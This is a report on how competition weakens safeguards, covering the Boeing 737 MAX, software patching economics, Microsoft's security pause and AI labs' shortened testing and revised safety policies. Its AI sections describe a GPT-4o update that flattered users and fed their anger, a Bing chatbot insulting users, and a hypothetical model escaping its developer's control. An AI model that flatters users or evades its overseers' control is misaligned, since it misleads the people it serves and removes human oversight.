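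The programme's two most senior managers said they were largely unaware of the contract. If that is true, the penalty may not have influenced their engineering decisions. But the promise behind it did, since the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, called Level B training a "design objective". The promise affected at least three safeguards.

The clearest example of Boeing knowingly accepting a weaker safeguard is its decision to leave a modern crew-alerting system out of the MAX. Boeing's other airliners had such a system, which helps pilots decide which of several faults to deal with first. In a 2012 presentation, Boeing staff warned that adding one to the MAX would create considerable cost and schedule risk and significantly affect training. Staff planned to ask the FAA for an exception on the grounds that the cost was out of proportion to the safety benefit, and the FAA agreed. Some experts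 think the system could have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two crashes.

Boeing also decided against synthetic airspeed, which estimates an aircraft's speed from other measurements and can help to reveal a faulty sensor. An engineer objected to leaving it out. According to the House committee, Boeing's reasons included cost and the risk that pilots would need simulator training. Synthetic airspeed might not have prevented the crashes, because engineers would also have had to make MCAS respond to any discrepancy it revealed.

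The third safeguard was information for regulators and pilots. Minutes from June 2013 record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing staff decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the more powerful version. Investigators could not establish whether the pilot knew about it, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

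Boeing replied that it had told regulators about MCAS many times, including about its wider operating range, and that FAA staff had seen it work in test flights. However, an international panel of regulators found that Boeing had not updated some important certification documents.

Boeing's managers also defended the training goal on safety grounds. A pilot might fly the old model in the morning and the MAX in the afternoon, so it helps if they behave alike. This is reasonable, but the reasons in the 2013 records for playing down MCAS are cost, certification and training.

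These documents show that Boeing worried about costs, deadlines and its customers' training bills. The connection with Airbus is more indirect. The A320neo probably made the promise more valuable, because an airline that has to retrain its pilots anyway has less reason to stay with Boeing. But Southwest flew only 737s and would have wanted cheap training even without the A320neo.

### Deadlines and the Renton factory

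Programme managers kept countdown clocks in a conference room to remind staff of approaching MAX milestones. The clocks are evidence that managers were in a hurry, but not that anyone shortened a test.

In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, warned the head of the 737 programme that tired workers and late parts were making mistakes more likely. He recommended stopping the line, but Boeing kept it running while raising output. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes Boeing's effort to maintain the pace of production partly to competition with the A320neo. Even without this competition, a large backlog of orders would have created much of the same pressure, because airlines were already waiting for their aircraft.

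It is unclear whether problems at the Renton factory contributed to either crash. Ethiopian investigators suspected that an electrical fault dating from production had disabled the sensor on the second aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

### The two crashes

The first aircraft to crash belonged to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor whose readings were wrong by 21 degrees. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down, but an extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser motor, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The following day, 29 October 2018, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people.

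A warning that the two sensors disagreed might have helped, but it did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft, including this one. Boeing had known about the defect for over a year without telling airlines or the FAA.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide.

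### How much did Airbus matter?

Delegated certification is one alternative explanation. The FAA allows some Boeing employees to approve work on its behalf, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. One of these employees approved the plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The engineer who asked about a single sensor in 2015 also had this authority, so delegation put someone in a position to notice the problem, but not to get it fixed.

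Delegation helps explain why the FAA missed the flaw, but not why Boeing wanted to draw less attention to MCAS. The FAA also did not always defer to Boeing on training. In 2015, its specialists did not mention MCAS, but they argued that several other new systems might require simulator training. They later accepted Boeing's answers.

Many current and former employees instead blame a culture of cost-cutting that they trace to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Between 2013 and 2019, Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends, so it could evidently have afforded more testing despite the threat from Airbus.

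Boeing's 787 Dreamliner supports this explanation. Boeing developed this new design before Airbus launched the A320neo, yet regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two battery failures. Investigators found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and inadequate oversight by the FAA. Boeing could therefore make similar mistakes without pressure from the A320neo.

Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond probably best explains why MCAS relied on a single sensor. FAA guidance already assumed that pilots would deal with a runaway stabiliser within four seconds, and the international panel found no studies to support that assumption. A false MCAS activation was also harder to recognise than an ordinary runaway stabiliser, because the faulty sensor set off several other warnings. The guidance was poor, but it does not explain why Boeing gave so little weight to its own test, in which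 a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond.

Competition with Airbus is therefore a good explanation for Boeing's choice to update the 737, a fairly good one for its resistance to extra training, and a weak one for the design of MCAS. As with UBS, the effort to catch up seems to have made existing weaknesses more dangerous. It is harder to say whether Boeing would have built a safer aircraft without the A320neo as a competitor, since it might have built an entirely different one.

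### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly. It also recommended simulator training for MAX pilots, abandoning the promise that they would not need it, which had shaped the programme.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law still let manufacturers' employees certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but required the FAA to approve each of them. It also required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, including those that act without a pilot's command.

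The law set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify new airliners without modern crew alerting. Two more versions of the MAX were not ready in time, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. Boeing had argued that pilots would be safer if all versions of the MAX had similar cockpits. The exemption may have been a sensible trade, but it shows that lawmakers can relax even a safety requirement written into law when it threatens an important product.

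On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without reinstalling the four bolts that held it in place. The 2020 law mainly covered design and certification, so it did little to prevent manufacturing mistakes like this one.

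### A limit on speed itself

Later that month, the FAA barred Boeing from raising MAX production above 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, reported that the FAA approved 47 a month in May 2026 and that Boeing was already studying further increases. CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month* describes the chief executive as cautious about going to 52, while CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* gives 52 as his target for 2027.

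The FAA still controls the pace of Boeing's production in late 2026. Boeing has built an additional assembly line, the North Line. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, that the line must pass an FAA audit before Boeing can start deliveries from it and speed up production.

A factory that skips checks may be able to deliver more aircraft. Once it reaches the monthly production limit, skipping checks no longer increases its output, so the temptation should be weaker. If the FAA also demands better quality before raising the limit, the factory has to work carefully to increase production. The FAA can easily count finished aircraft, and unlike with a rule that requires a particular test, it does not have to guess which check the factory will neglect next.

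The limit is also costly for Boeing. *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate* (Corry, 2026) reports a backlog of 4,870 aircraft and a long-term target of 63 a month. Clearing that backlog would take about eight and a half years at 47 a month, compared with about six and a half at 63. Boeing cannot avoid the limit by moving production elsewhere, because it needs the FAA's approval to deliver aircraft.

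But the FAA's limit applies only to Boeing, so it may increase the company's fear of falling further behind Airbus while reducing the reward for rushing. Workers may still hurry to reach the limit if production is below it. A production cap also would not have prevented the flaws in MCAS, which came from design choices Boeing made before it delivered the first MAX. To reduce the pressure during design, a regulator would have to slow the development schedule, which is much harder to measure than monthly output.

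The cap's effect on quality is hard to isolate because the FAA also increased its inspections after the door-plug failure. At times, Boeing would also have been building slowly even without the cap. For much of 2024, it built fewer aircraft than the cap allowed. More recently, a shortage of wings delayed its attempt to stabilise production at 47 aircraft a month, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*.

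## Software releases and security patches

An aircraft maker that finds a fault after delivery may have to repair every aircraft by hand, but a software company can write one correction, called a patch, and send it to every customer at almost no extra cost. A software company that launches early to beat a rival may therefore be careless, or it may be sensibly postponing some repairs until after the sale.

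### Why it can pay to sell first and fix later

In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang explain why a large market gives a software firm good reason to release a buggier product early and repair it later. Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand people use the program or a hundred million, so the cost per copy is tiny in a large market. With physical goods, repair costs rise with every item sold, and in their model market size does not affect quality.

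Suppose a firm could launch six months early by skipping some tests. Launching early would bring in an extra $10 per copy but leave 40 more faults in the product. Until the firm fixes them, the faults cost it $4 per copy in refunds and customer support. Each patch costs $50,000 to write, or $2 million for all 40. The firm gains $6 per copy, so launching early is profitable after paying for the patches if it sells more than about 333,000 copies. A manufacturer with the same figures might have to pay $15 per item for a recall instead of writing patches, so launching early would lose it $9 per item however many it sold.

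| Copies or items sold | Software firm's gain from launching early | Manufacturer's gain from launching early |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −$1.4 million | −$0.9 million |
| 250,000 | −$0.5 million | −$2.25 million |
| 1,000,000 | +$4 million | −$9 million |

If the software firm's managers hear that a rival is nearly ready and now think an early launch is worth $14 per copy instead of $10, the break-even point drops to 200,000 copies. A firm that expects to sell 250,000 copies would then expect to gain $0.5 million by launching early, instead of losing $0.5 million. Fear of the rival changes the decision only because patches are cheap. Even at $14 per item, the manufacturer would still lose $5 on each one.

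Customers can be better off with an early release, even if it has more bugs. In the model, a software monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, probably because it cannot collect all of the benefit customers get from having the product sooner. An earlier version of the paper, by Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), included a competitor. The firm with the more valuable product then launched earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, but it also invested more in patching, and customers got more value from the product overall.

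*Patching the Cloud* compared software that the vendor runs on its own computers with software that customers install. In its model, the vendor does best by releasing the software it runs itself earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller proportion of them, even though it pays more of the cost of those defects. The results describe what a profit-seeking firm should do and do not show how real firms behave.

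### Firefox's answer to Chrome

Testing the theory requires separate measures of how often a firm releases software, how many faults each release contains and how quickly the firm repairs them. Suppose one browser is released with ten serious flaws and its maker fixes each in 6 days, while another is released with five and its maker fixes each in 16 days. The first browser's users face 60 flaw-days of exposure and the second's face 80. A study that counted only the flaws at release would wrongly rank the first browser as the riskier one.

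In 2011 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, cut the time between major versions from about a year to six weeks, partly because of competition from Google's Chrome. Khomh, Adams and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* that Chrome was already releasing new versions rapidly and was taking users from Firefox. A Mozilla engineer later recalled that "Firefox 4 was a crisis time for Firefox and Mozilla", because that version had taken so long to finish.

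Under the new schedule, Mozilla released a version every six weeks but took longer than that to build and test each one. Every version spent six weeks in each of three test channels, with roughly 100,000, 1 million and 10 million users, before it went out to more than 100 million. If a feature needed more work, Mozilla switched it off and left it for a later version. Organisations usually cut testing short when they fix both the launch date and the contents of a product. Mozilla fixed only the date, so a team running late could wait six weeks for the next release instead of rushing.

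Khomh and colleagues compared versions from before and after the change, using crash reports from 2010 and 2011 and the bugs testers had linked to those crashes.

| Measure | After the move to six-week releases |
|---|---|
| Bugs reported per day after release | No significant change |
| Crashes per day | No significant change |
| Median running time before a crash | Fell from 660 seconds to 360 |
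| Median time to fix a bug found after release | Fell from 16 days to 6 |
| Share of bugs found after release that developers fixed | Fell from at least half in almost every version to less than half in every version |

Users did not report more faults, but when Firefox crashed, it did so sooner after they opened it. These running times cover only sessions that ended in a crash, so they do not show how often Firefox crashed. The faster schedule may not be the cause. One of the two Mozilla engineers who commented on the findings said that running times fell at around the time of Firefox 4, which was the last version on the old schedule and had brought large unrelated changes.

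The new release schedule may not account for all of the improvement in repair time. The measure covers only the bugs that developers fixed, and one engineer said that harder bugs were now slipping to later versions. If so, the typical repair may have become quicker partly because the bugs being fixed were easier. Mozilla also had more active developers, with an average of 227 a month under the new schedule compared with 145 before.

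A real competitive threat led Mozilla to release new versions of Firefox much faster, without a clear fall in quality at release. The faster releases seem to have left more known bugs unfixed. Business customers also struggled to keep up with so many new versions, and Mozilla began offering them an edition with a slower release schedule.

Two studies of Maven, a public repository of Java code, also link frequent releases with better security. *Faster Releases, Fewer Risks* (2025) found that packages with more frequent releases had fewer known vulnerabilities in the outside code they relied on, with a correlation of about −0.5. *Chasing the Clock* (2025) found that libraries with more frequent releases tended to fix their own vulnerabilities sooner, but the correlation was weaker, at −0.25. Active, well-staffed projects probably release more often and also keep up with security, so these figures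 do not show that releasing more often makes software safer. Nor do they show whether the developers were worried about a rival.

### Do rivals speed up repairs?

Products from different companies often contain the same vulnerability, a flaw that attackers can exploit, because they share code or a design. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, estimated how competition affects repair times by comparing flaws shared by different numbers of vendors. Vendors patched faster when rivals in the same market had the same flaw, and also when companies in other markets had it.

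Companies can speed up each other's patches even when they don't compete for the same customers. A company that releases a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, which endangers the customers of every vendor that has yet to fix it. An earlier version of the research, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), estimated that this threat brought patches forward by about 24 days. Competition within a market, where customers can compare vendors and punish slow ones, brought them forward by 52 days. Vendors with larger sales were also faster, as the economics of patching would predict.

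With security patches, fear of falling behind seems to strengthen a safeguard, probably because customers can see which vendor patched last but cannot easily see which one cut its testing short before launch. Airlines likewise responded to crashes by selling aircraft, a step the public could see.

In *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, Jo (2024) studied web browser patches from 2009 to 2018 and found instead that vendors could respond faster in more concentrated markets, although the benefit weakened when one vendor became very dominant. Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality and earn money from advertising and search.

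An earlier version of the work, Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, includes a model that shows why fewer rivals might help. Each of n firms chooses how much security to provide, and users who are willing to switch divide themselves among the firms in proportion to their security. If B is the share of users who never switch, a is the revenue from each user and φ is a measure of how costly security is, each firm chooses a security level of:

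√[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

In this model, a monopolist provides no security at all because its users have no alternative. Security is highest with two firms. With four firms, each provides 87% as much as it would with two, and with eight, 66% as much, because each firm can win fewer users by improving its security. Loyal users also weaken the incentive to improve. If half of all users would never switch, security is 29% lower than if all users were willing to switch.

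Jo tested the model on 586 records of browser vulnerabilities from 2007 to 2016. Vendors took an average of 100 days to patch them, and were about five days faster with one fewer competitor. Dominant vendors were slower, but this result was statistically significant with only one of her two methods. Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of the 586 records, so the findings may depend heavily on how Microsoft behaved as its market changed.

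Outside deadlines were much more strongly associated with patching speed than competition was. The organisations that reported these flaws to vendors usually kept them secret for three to six months and then published them. When they published on time, vendors had patched about 50 days sooner, ten times the difference associated with one fewer competitor. Part of this association may arise because organisations can publish as soon as a patch is out, so faster patches lead to earlier publication.

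The two lines of research are fairly easy to reconcile because they measured competition differently. Arora and colleagues asked whether other vendors had the same flaw, while Jo counted the firms in a market. Two browsers competing closely for the same users may put more pressure on each other than eight that each have a small share, just as athletes took more risk when a rival was within reach. But both studies measured how quickly vendors repaired flaws. Competition could make vendors patch faster and still be one reason their products had so many flaws at release.

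### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In early 2002 Microsoft went beyond faster patching and stopped developing new versions of Windows so that its programmers could look for security flaws. The year before, attackers had released Code Red and Nimda, worms that spread between computers by themselves. Swoyer (2003), in *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress*, adds that one of Microsoft's own security updates had made customers' email servers fail.

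The problem had built up over many years. *Viewpoint* (2003), a trade magazine commentary, said Microsoft had previously packed in as many features as possible and turned most of them on by default. Every active feature gives attackers another way in. This approach is consistent with valuing sales more than security, but it does not show that Microsoft feared a particular rival.

In January 2002, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, sent all staff a memo that made security a priority under the name "Trustworthy Computing". According to eWeek, the company took more than 70 development teams off their projects in February for security training and delayed its new server software in March.

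Accounts differ on how long Microsoft paused Windows development to review security, perhaps because they cover different activities. Howard and Lipner (2003) wrote in *Inside the Windows security push* that the Windows team spent two months examining its designs, code and documentation. Thurrott (2002) reported in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* that Microsoft halted development of the server software and two major Windows updates for 10 to 12 weeks.

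Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, explain in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005) that during the company's security pause, teams had to do in a short period work they should have spread over the whole project. The pause significantly affected plans, staffing and schedules, and would have been much harder without top management's support.

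Microsoft then made security work a regular part of development. Programmers had to consider early on how someone might attack each component and take security training every year. A team from outside the development group had to review each product before it could go on sale. For Windows Server 2003, the first server version released after the pause, this review significantly affected which features were on by default. An outside team is useful when a company is in a hurry, because the people judging whether the product is ready are not the ones under pressure to finish it.

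Microsoft counted the security bulletins it issued to announce fixes for flaws. Microsoft reported these figures in 2004:

| Product | Before the security work | After the security work | Period compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server software (serious flaws only) | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on sale, Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 |
| SQL Server 2000, a database | 13 | 3 | 15 months before and after an update |
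| Exchange 2000, an email server | 7 | 1 | 21 months before and after an update |

The fall in the first row is 78%. Other counts show a smaller but still large improvement. Howard said in an interview that Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer serious vulnerabilities than Windows 2000 in its first year, according to Microsoft. eWeek reported that the company also cited 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, which is a fall of 61%.

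All these figures come from Microsoft, which also decided what deserved a bulletin. Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows security, told Swoyer that he distrusted bulletin counts because Microsoft fixed some flaws in larger updates without announcing them. The counts for SQL Server and Exchange might have fallen anyway as the products aged and researchers found the easier flaws. But the counts fell for three products, and by a large amount for Windows, so the security work probably reduced the number of flaws. The work did much less for people using older versions, who were the vast majority of Windows users in 2003.

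### Could Microsoft afford to wait because it was dominant?

Microsoft probably lost less by delaying because many of its customers relied on programs that ran only on Windows. Those waiting for the new server software could also keep using the old version, which Microsoft had sold them too. Launching two months sooner, as in the earlier example, would have won Microsoft few extra customers. A smaller company with a rival about to launch might have lost much more by waiting.

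A firm may be able to pause without wanting to. In Jo's model, a firm with many loyal users has little reason to spend on security, and Microsoft had tolerated weak security for years while it was dominant. The worms gave it a reason to change. Lipner and Howard wrote that market forces were partly driving the demand for security, which suggests Microsoft was worried about losing its customers' trust. Cooper believed Gates was serious, but thought Microsoft's marketing-driven culture was still strong and that its managers would have to change it while keeping shareholders happy.

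There is no good estimate of the sales Microsoft lost through the delay, so how much its market position mattered is a matter of judgement. Mozilla had only about a quarter of the browser market and was losing users, yet it set up its series of test channels as part of its move to faster releases. A dominant position may help a company stop work for two months, but a company under more pressure can still protect its testing by postponing unfinished features.

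### When fixing it later fails

A patch protects only the people who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows, but many organisations were still running the vulnerable version when malicious programs began to exploit it. In May, a program called WannaCry attacked computers around the world, including some in English hospitals, and another called Petya used the same flaw in June.

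Infosecurity Magazine's *Software Vulnerabilities Take Almost Nine Months to Patch* reports that organisations took an average of eight and a half months to fix a security flaw, 47% longer than five years earlier. The figures come from Veracode, which sells security testing and so benefits from concern about the problem.

A software company may bear little of the cost of a flaw in its product. *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?* (Ottonello and Rizzo, 2024) linked vulnerabilities found between 2006 and 2023 to the software companies responsible and to their customers. After the discovery of a flaw, customers suffered more cyberattacks, invested less and had slower sales growth. The software company's share price fell by only about 0.25% in the three days around the announcement. When attackers used such a flaw against a customer, that customer's share price fell by more than 1%.

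Even a quick patch that everyone installs cannot recover stolen secrets or bring back someone who has died. The firm in the earlier example expected to gain $0.5 million by launching before its rival. We can assume that, until it patches the extra faults, there is a 2% chance each month that someone will use them to do $50 million of permanent damage to customers. If the patches take two months, the average loss to customers is about $2 million, four times what the firm gains. Patching in one month halves that loss, but only more testing before launch could avoid it altogether.

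The case for selling software first and fixing it later depends on the harm being small or reversible, which also matters for rushed AI launches. With the 737 MAX, the harm was neither. Boeing could fix the fault in MCAS with a software update, but the second crash happened before the update was ready.

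## AI developers: testing time, launches and safety commitments

AI developers can replace a faulty chatbot within hours, so they have the same reason as other software companies to launch early and repair later. Repairing later works less well if a model helps someone make a weapon or breaks into another company's computers before anyone notices the fault. The public record of how developers have decided when to launch is short, and consists mostly of the companies' own documents and press reports that quote unnamed staff.

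### Bing and Bard

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Google, which dominated web search and had built similar chatbots without releasing them, treated ChatGPT's success as an emergency. In January 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google had also created a fast track, called the Green Lane, for the reviews that check whether its AI is fair and ethical. This evidence is unusually direct because it links a threat that managers took seriously to a change to a particular safeguard.

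Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in March. In April, Bloomberg reported that the head of Google's AI governance team, Jen Gennai, had overruled a risk assessment in which her staff concluded that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra protections. On either account, managers had a list of risks and went ahead, which fits knowingly accepting danger better than failing to look for it.

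Microsoft unveiled a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, the day after Google announced Bard. Microsoft had only a few per cent of the search market, so it was the laggard and Google was the threatened leader. Within days, the Bing chatbot had insulted some users and told a journalist that it loved him. Microsoft said it had not fully expected people to chat with Bing for entertainment and that long conversations could confuse the model, and it limited conversations to five questions. This looks more like a reduced search for risks, since the company's tests had missed a way of using the product that users found within a week.

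In an internal email that the *New York Times* later obtained, a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He was arguably right about Bing, because Microsoft fixed the worst behaviour quickly and the harm seems to have been small.

A more serious lapse may have had little to do with the race. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. The test began in 2022, so the rush of early 2023 did not cause it.

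### From months of testing to days

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that testing took nine days and that executives wanted to launch before Google's conference. OpenAI told the *Post* that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

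This looks like a safeguard weakened by lost time, but the managers had picked the launch date with a rival in mind.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test recent models, compared with several months in the past. People who knew about the tests blamed competition for the shorter testing time. GPT-4 had about six months of testing, and one person who had worked on it said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

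Four days after that report, OpenAI gave a technical reason for the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. It added that experts would still examine some questions in depth. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after the reports of shorter reviews.

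Shorter testing can be just as thorough if a computer runs in a day the same questions that once took people a month. But the person who tested GPT-4 described discoveries that came from people exploring an unfamiliar model for a long time. Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has yet written a test for, which a rushed team would be most likely to miss. The reports do not give the number of hours or the list of tests for each model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction in testing time came from efficiency.

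### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said publicly that its automated tests had looked good and that the small share of users who trialled the update had seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and decided to launch. It called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases.

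OpenAI's account does not mention rivals. Competition for users might have made the company more inclined to trust a popularity test over its own testers, but a company with no rivals could make the same mistake, because users' approval is easy to measure and flattery earns it. The New York garages that passed too many cars also pleased their customers by doing the job badly, although they did so deliberately. This case is therefore an example of weakened safeguards, but it is poor evidence that fear of falling behind weakened them.

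### A clause about other companies' releases

Developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models have published frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what protections each ability requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under the 2025 version, a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing ways of causing such harm, must have sufficient protections before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create new ways of causing such harm, must also have sufficient protections during development.

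The same version included a new clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions. OpenAI would first:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had really changed
- publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
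- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Under these conditions, OpenAI would break its own policy if it lowered its standards in secret or in response to a rumour about a rival's model. But OpenAI itself decides whether the first, third and fourth conditions hold, and its announcement contains no promise to restore the old requirements if the rival later improves. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

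Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, included an exception similar to OpenAI's in footnote 17 of the policy it had in force in May 2025. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own addition to the danger would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act.

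Neither company has announced using its exception. The clauses matter mainly because they show what each company expects to do under pressure.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each with protections that a model must have once it reaches certain capabilities. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

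The May 2025 version set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed the third level of protection and it could not provide that protection at once. The company would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the model's weights, the learned settings that make it work. It would also pause training of any comparably capable model until its security was good enough. Anthropic thought it would rarely need these stronger steps.

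The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this structure. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the most capable models, the recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. For example, they call for a strong argument that even the best-equipped governments could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

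Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately end up with a result that none of them wants. It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

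In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) listed three further difficulties. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not resolved the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the protections for later levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

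Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause by defining the later levels to be easy to meet. It said it rejected this option because doing so would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

An appendix sets out the three promises that still depend on competitors. The first two apply only to models that could dramatically speed up research, which for now means research on AI itself. The last row of this table, which is not in the appendix, shows the case that these promises do not cover.

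| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that Anthropic is ahead and no competitor will soon catch up | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor at this level can contain the risk | Match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed to do so |
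| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor with weak protections is level or ahead | No promise to delay |

The practical loss may be smaller than it sounds. Footnote 17 had already given Anthropic a way out, and the company had never properly defined the levels above the third. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and added regular public risk reports, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

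Under its old policy, Anthropic had to pause unless a rival's conduct justified an exception. Under the new one, it has to delay only if it has clear evidence about its rivals, and it makes no promise when the evidence is unclear. This design is weak if managers tend to exaggerate the threat from competitors, as the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey did. An AI developer that made the same mistake would conclude that it had no significant lead, and its promise to delay would no longer apply.

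In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* saying that it might also pause in cases the appendix does not cover, and would strongly consider doing so. The sentence allows a pause but does not require one. Anthropic described the changes in that version as mostly clarifications. The sentence remains in version 3.4, from July, which Anthropic listed as the current version on 2 December.

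This revision has the clearest stated link in the AI record between rivals and a weaker safeguard, because Anthropic itself gave competitors' behaviour as a reason. But the revision weakened a promise about future models, and nobody has pointed to a model that Anthropic released with fewer protections because of the change. Two of its other reasons, the unclear tests and the impossible security standard, would still apply if it had no rivals.

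### Does a rival's release make your own less dangerous?

These clauses look reasonable to a company that expects its rivals to behave badly. A promise it cannot keep is worth little, and it may be better to admit that in advance than to break the promise quietly under pressure. A public announcement that standards are falling would also warn governments. Anthropic's main argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that if a careful developer stops, its customers and researchers may go to a careless one, and the danger could be just as great.

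Whether one more unsafe model adds much danger depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a rival releases a model with no protection against misuse, creating a 2% chance of disaster each year. If a second company then releases an equally capable model without protection, the chance stays close to 2%, because people who want to build a weapon can already use the rival's model.

Each additional unprotected model adds to the risk of an accident. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster by escaping its developer's control. With two such models, the chance of at least one disaster is 3.96%, so the second company has nearly doubled the risk. With five, it is 9.6%. Each company could say it was only responding to the others, but each would have added almost as much risk as the first.

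OpenAI's third condition, that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, should allow an adjustment for some misuse risks but almost never for accidents. In its old footnote, Anthropic assumed that its own contribution would be small. Even for misuse, an adjustment is justified only if the developer's model is no more capable than the one already available. A frontier developer that lowers its protections because a weaker model is available would give attackers new capabilities.

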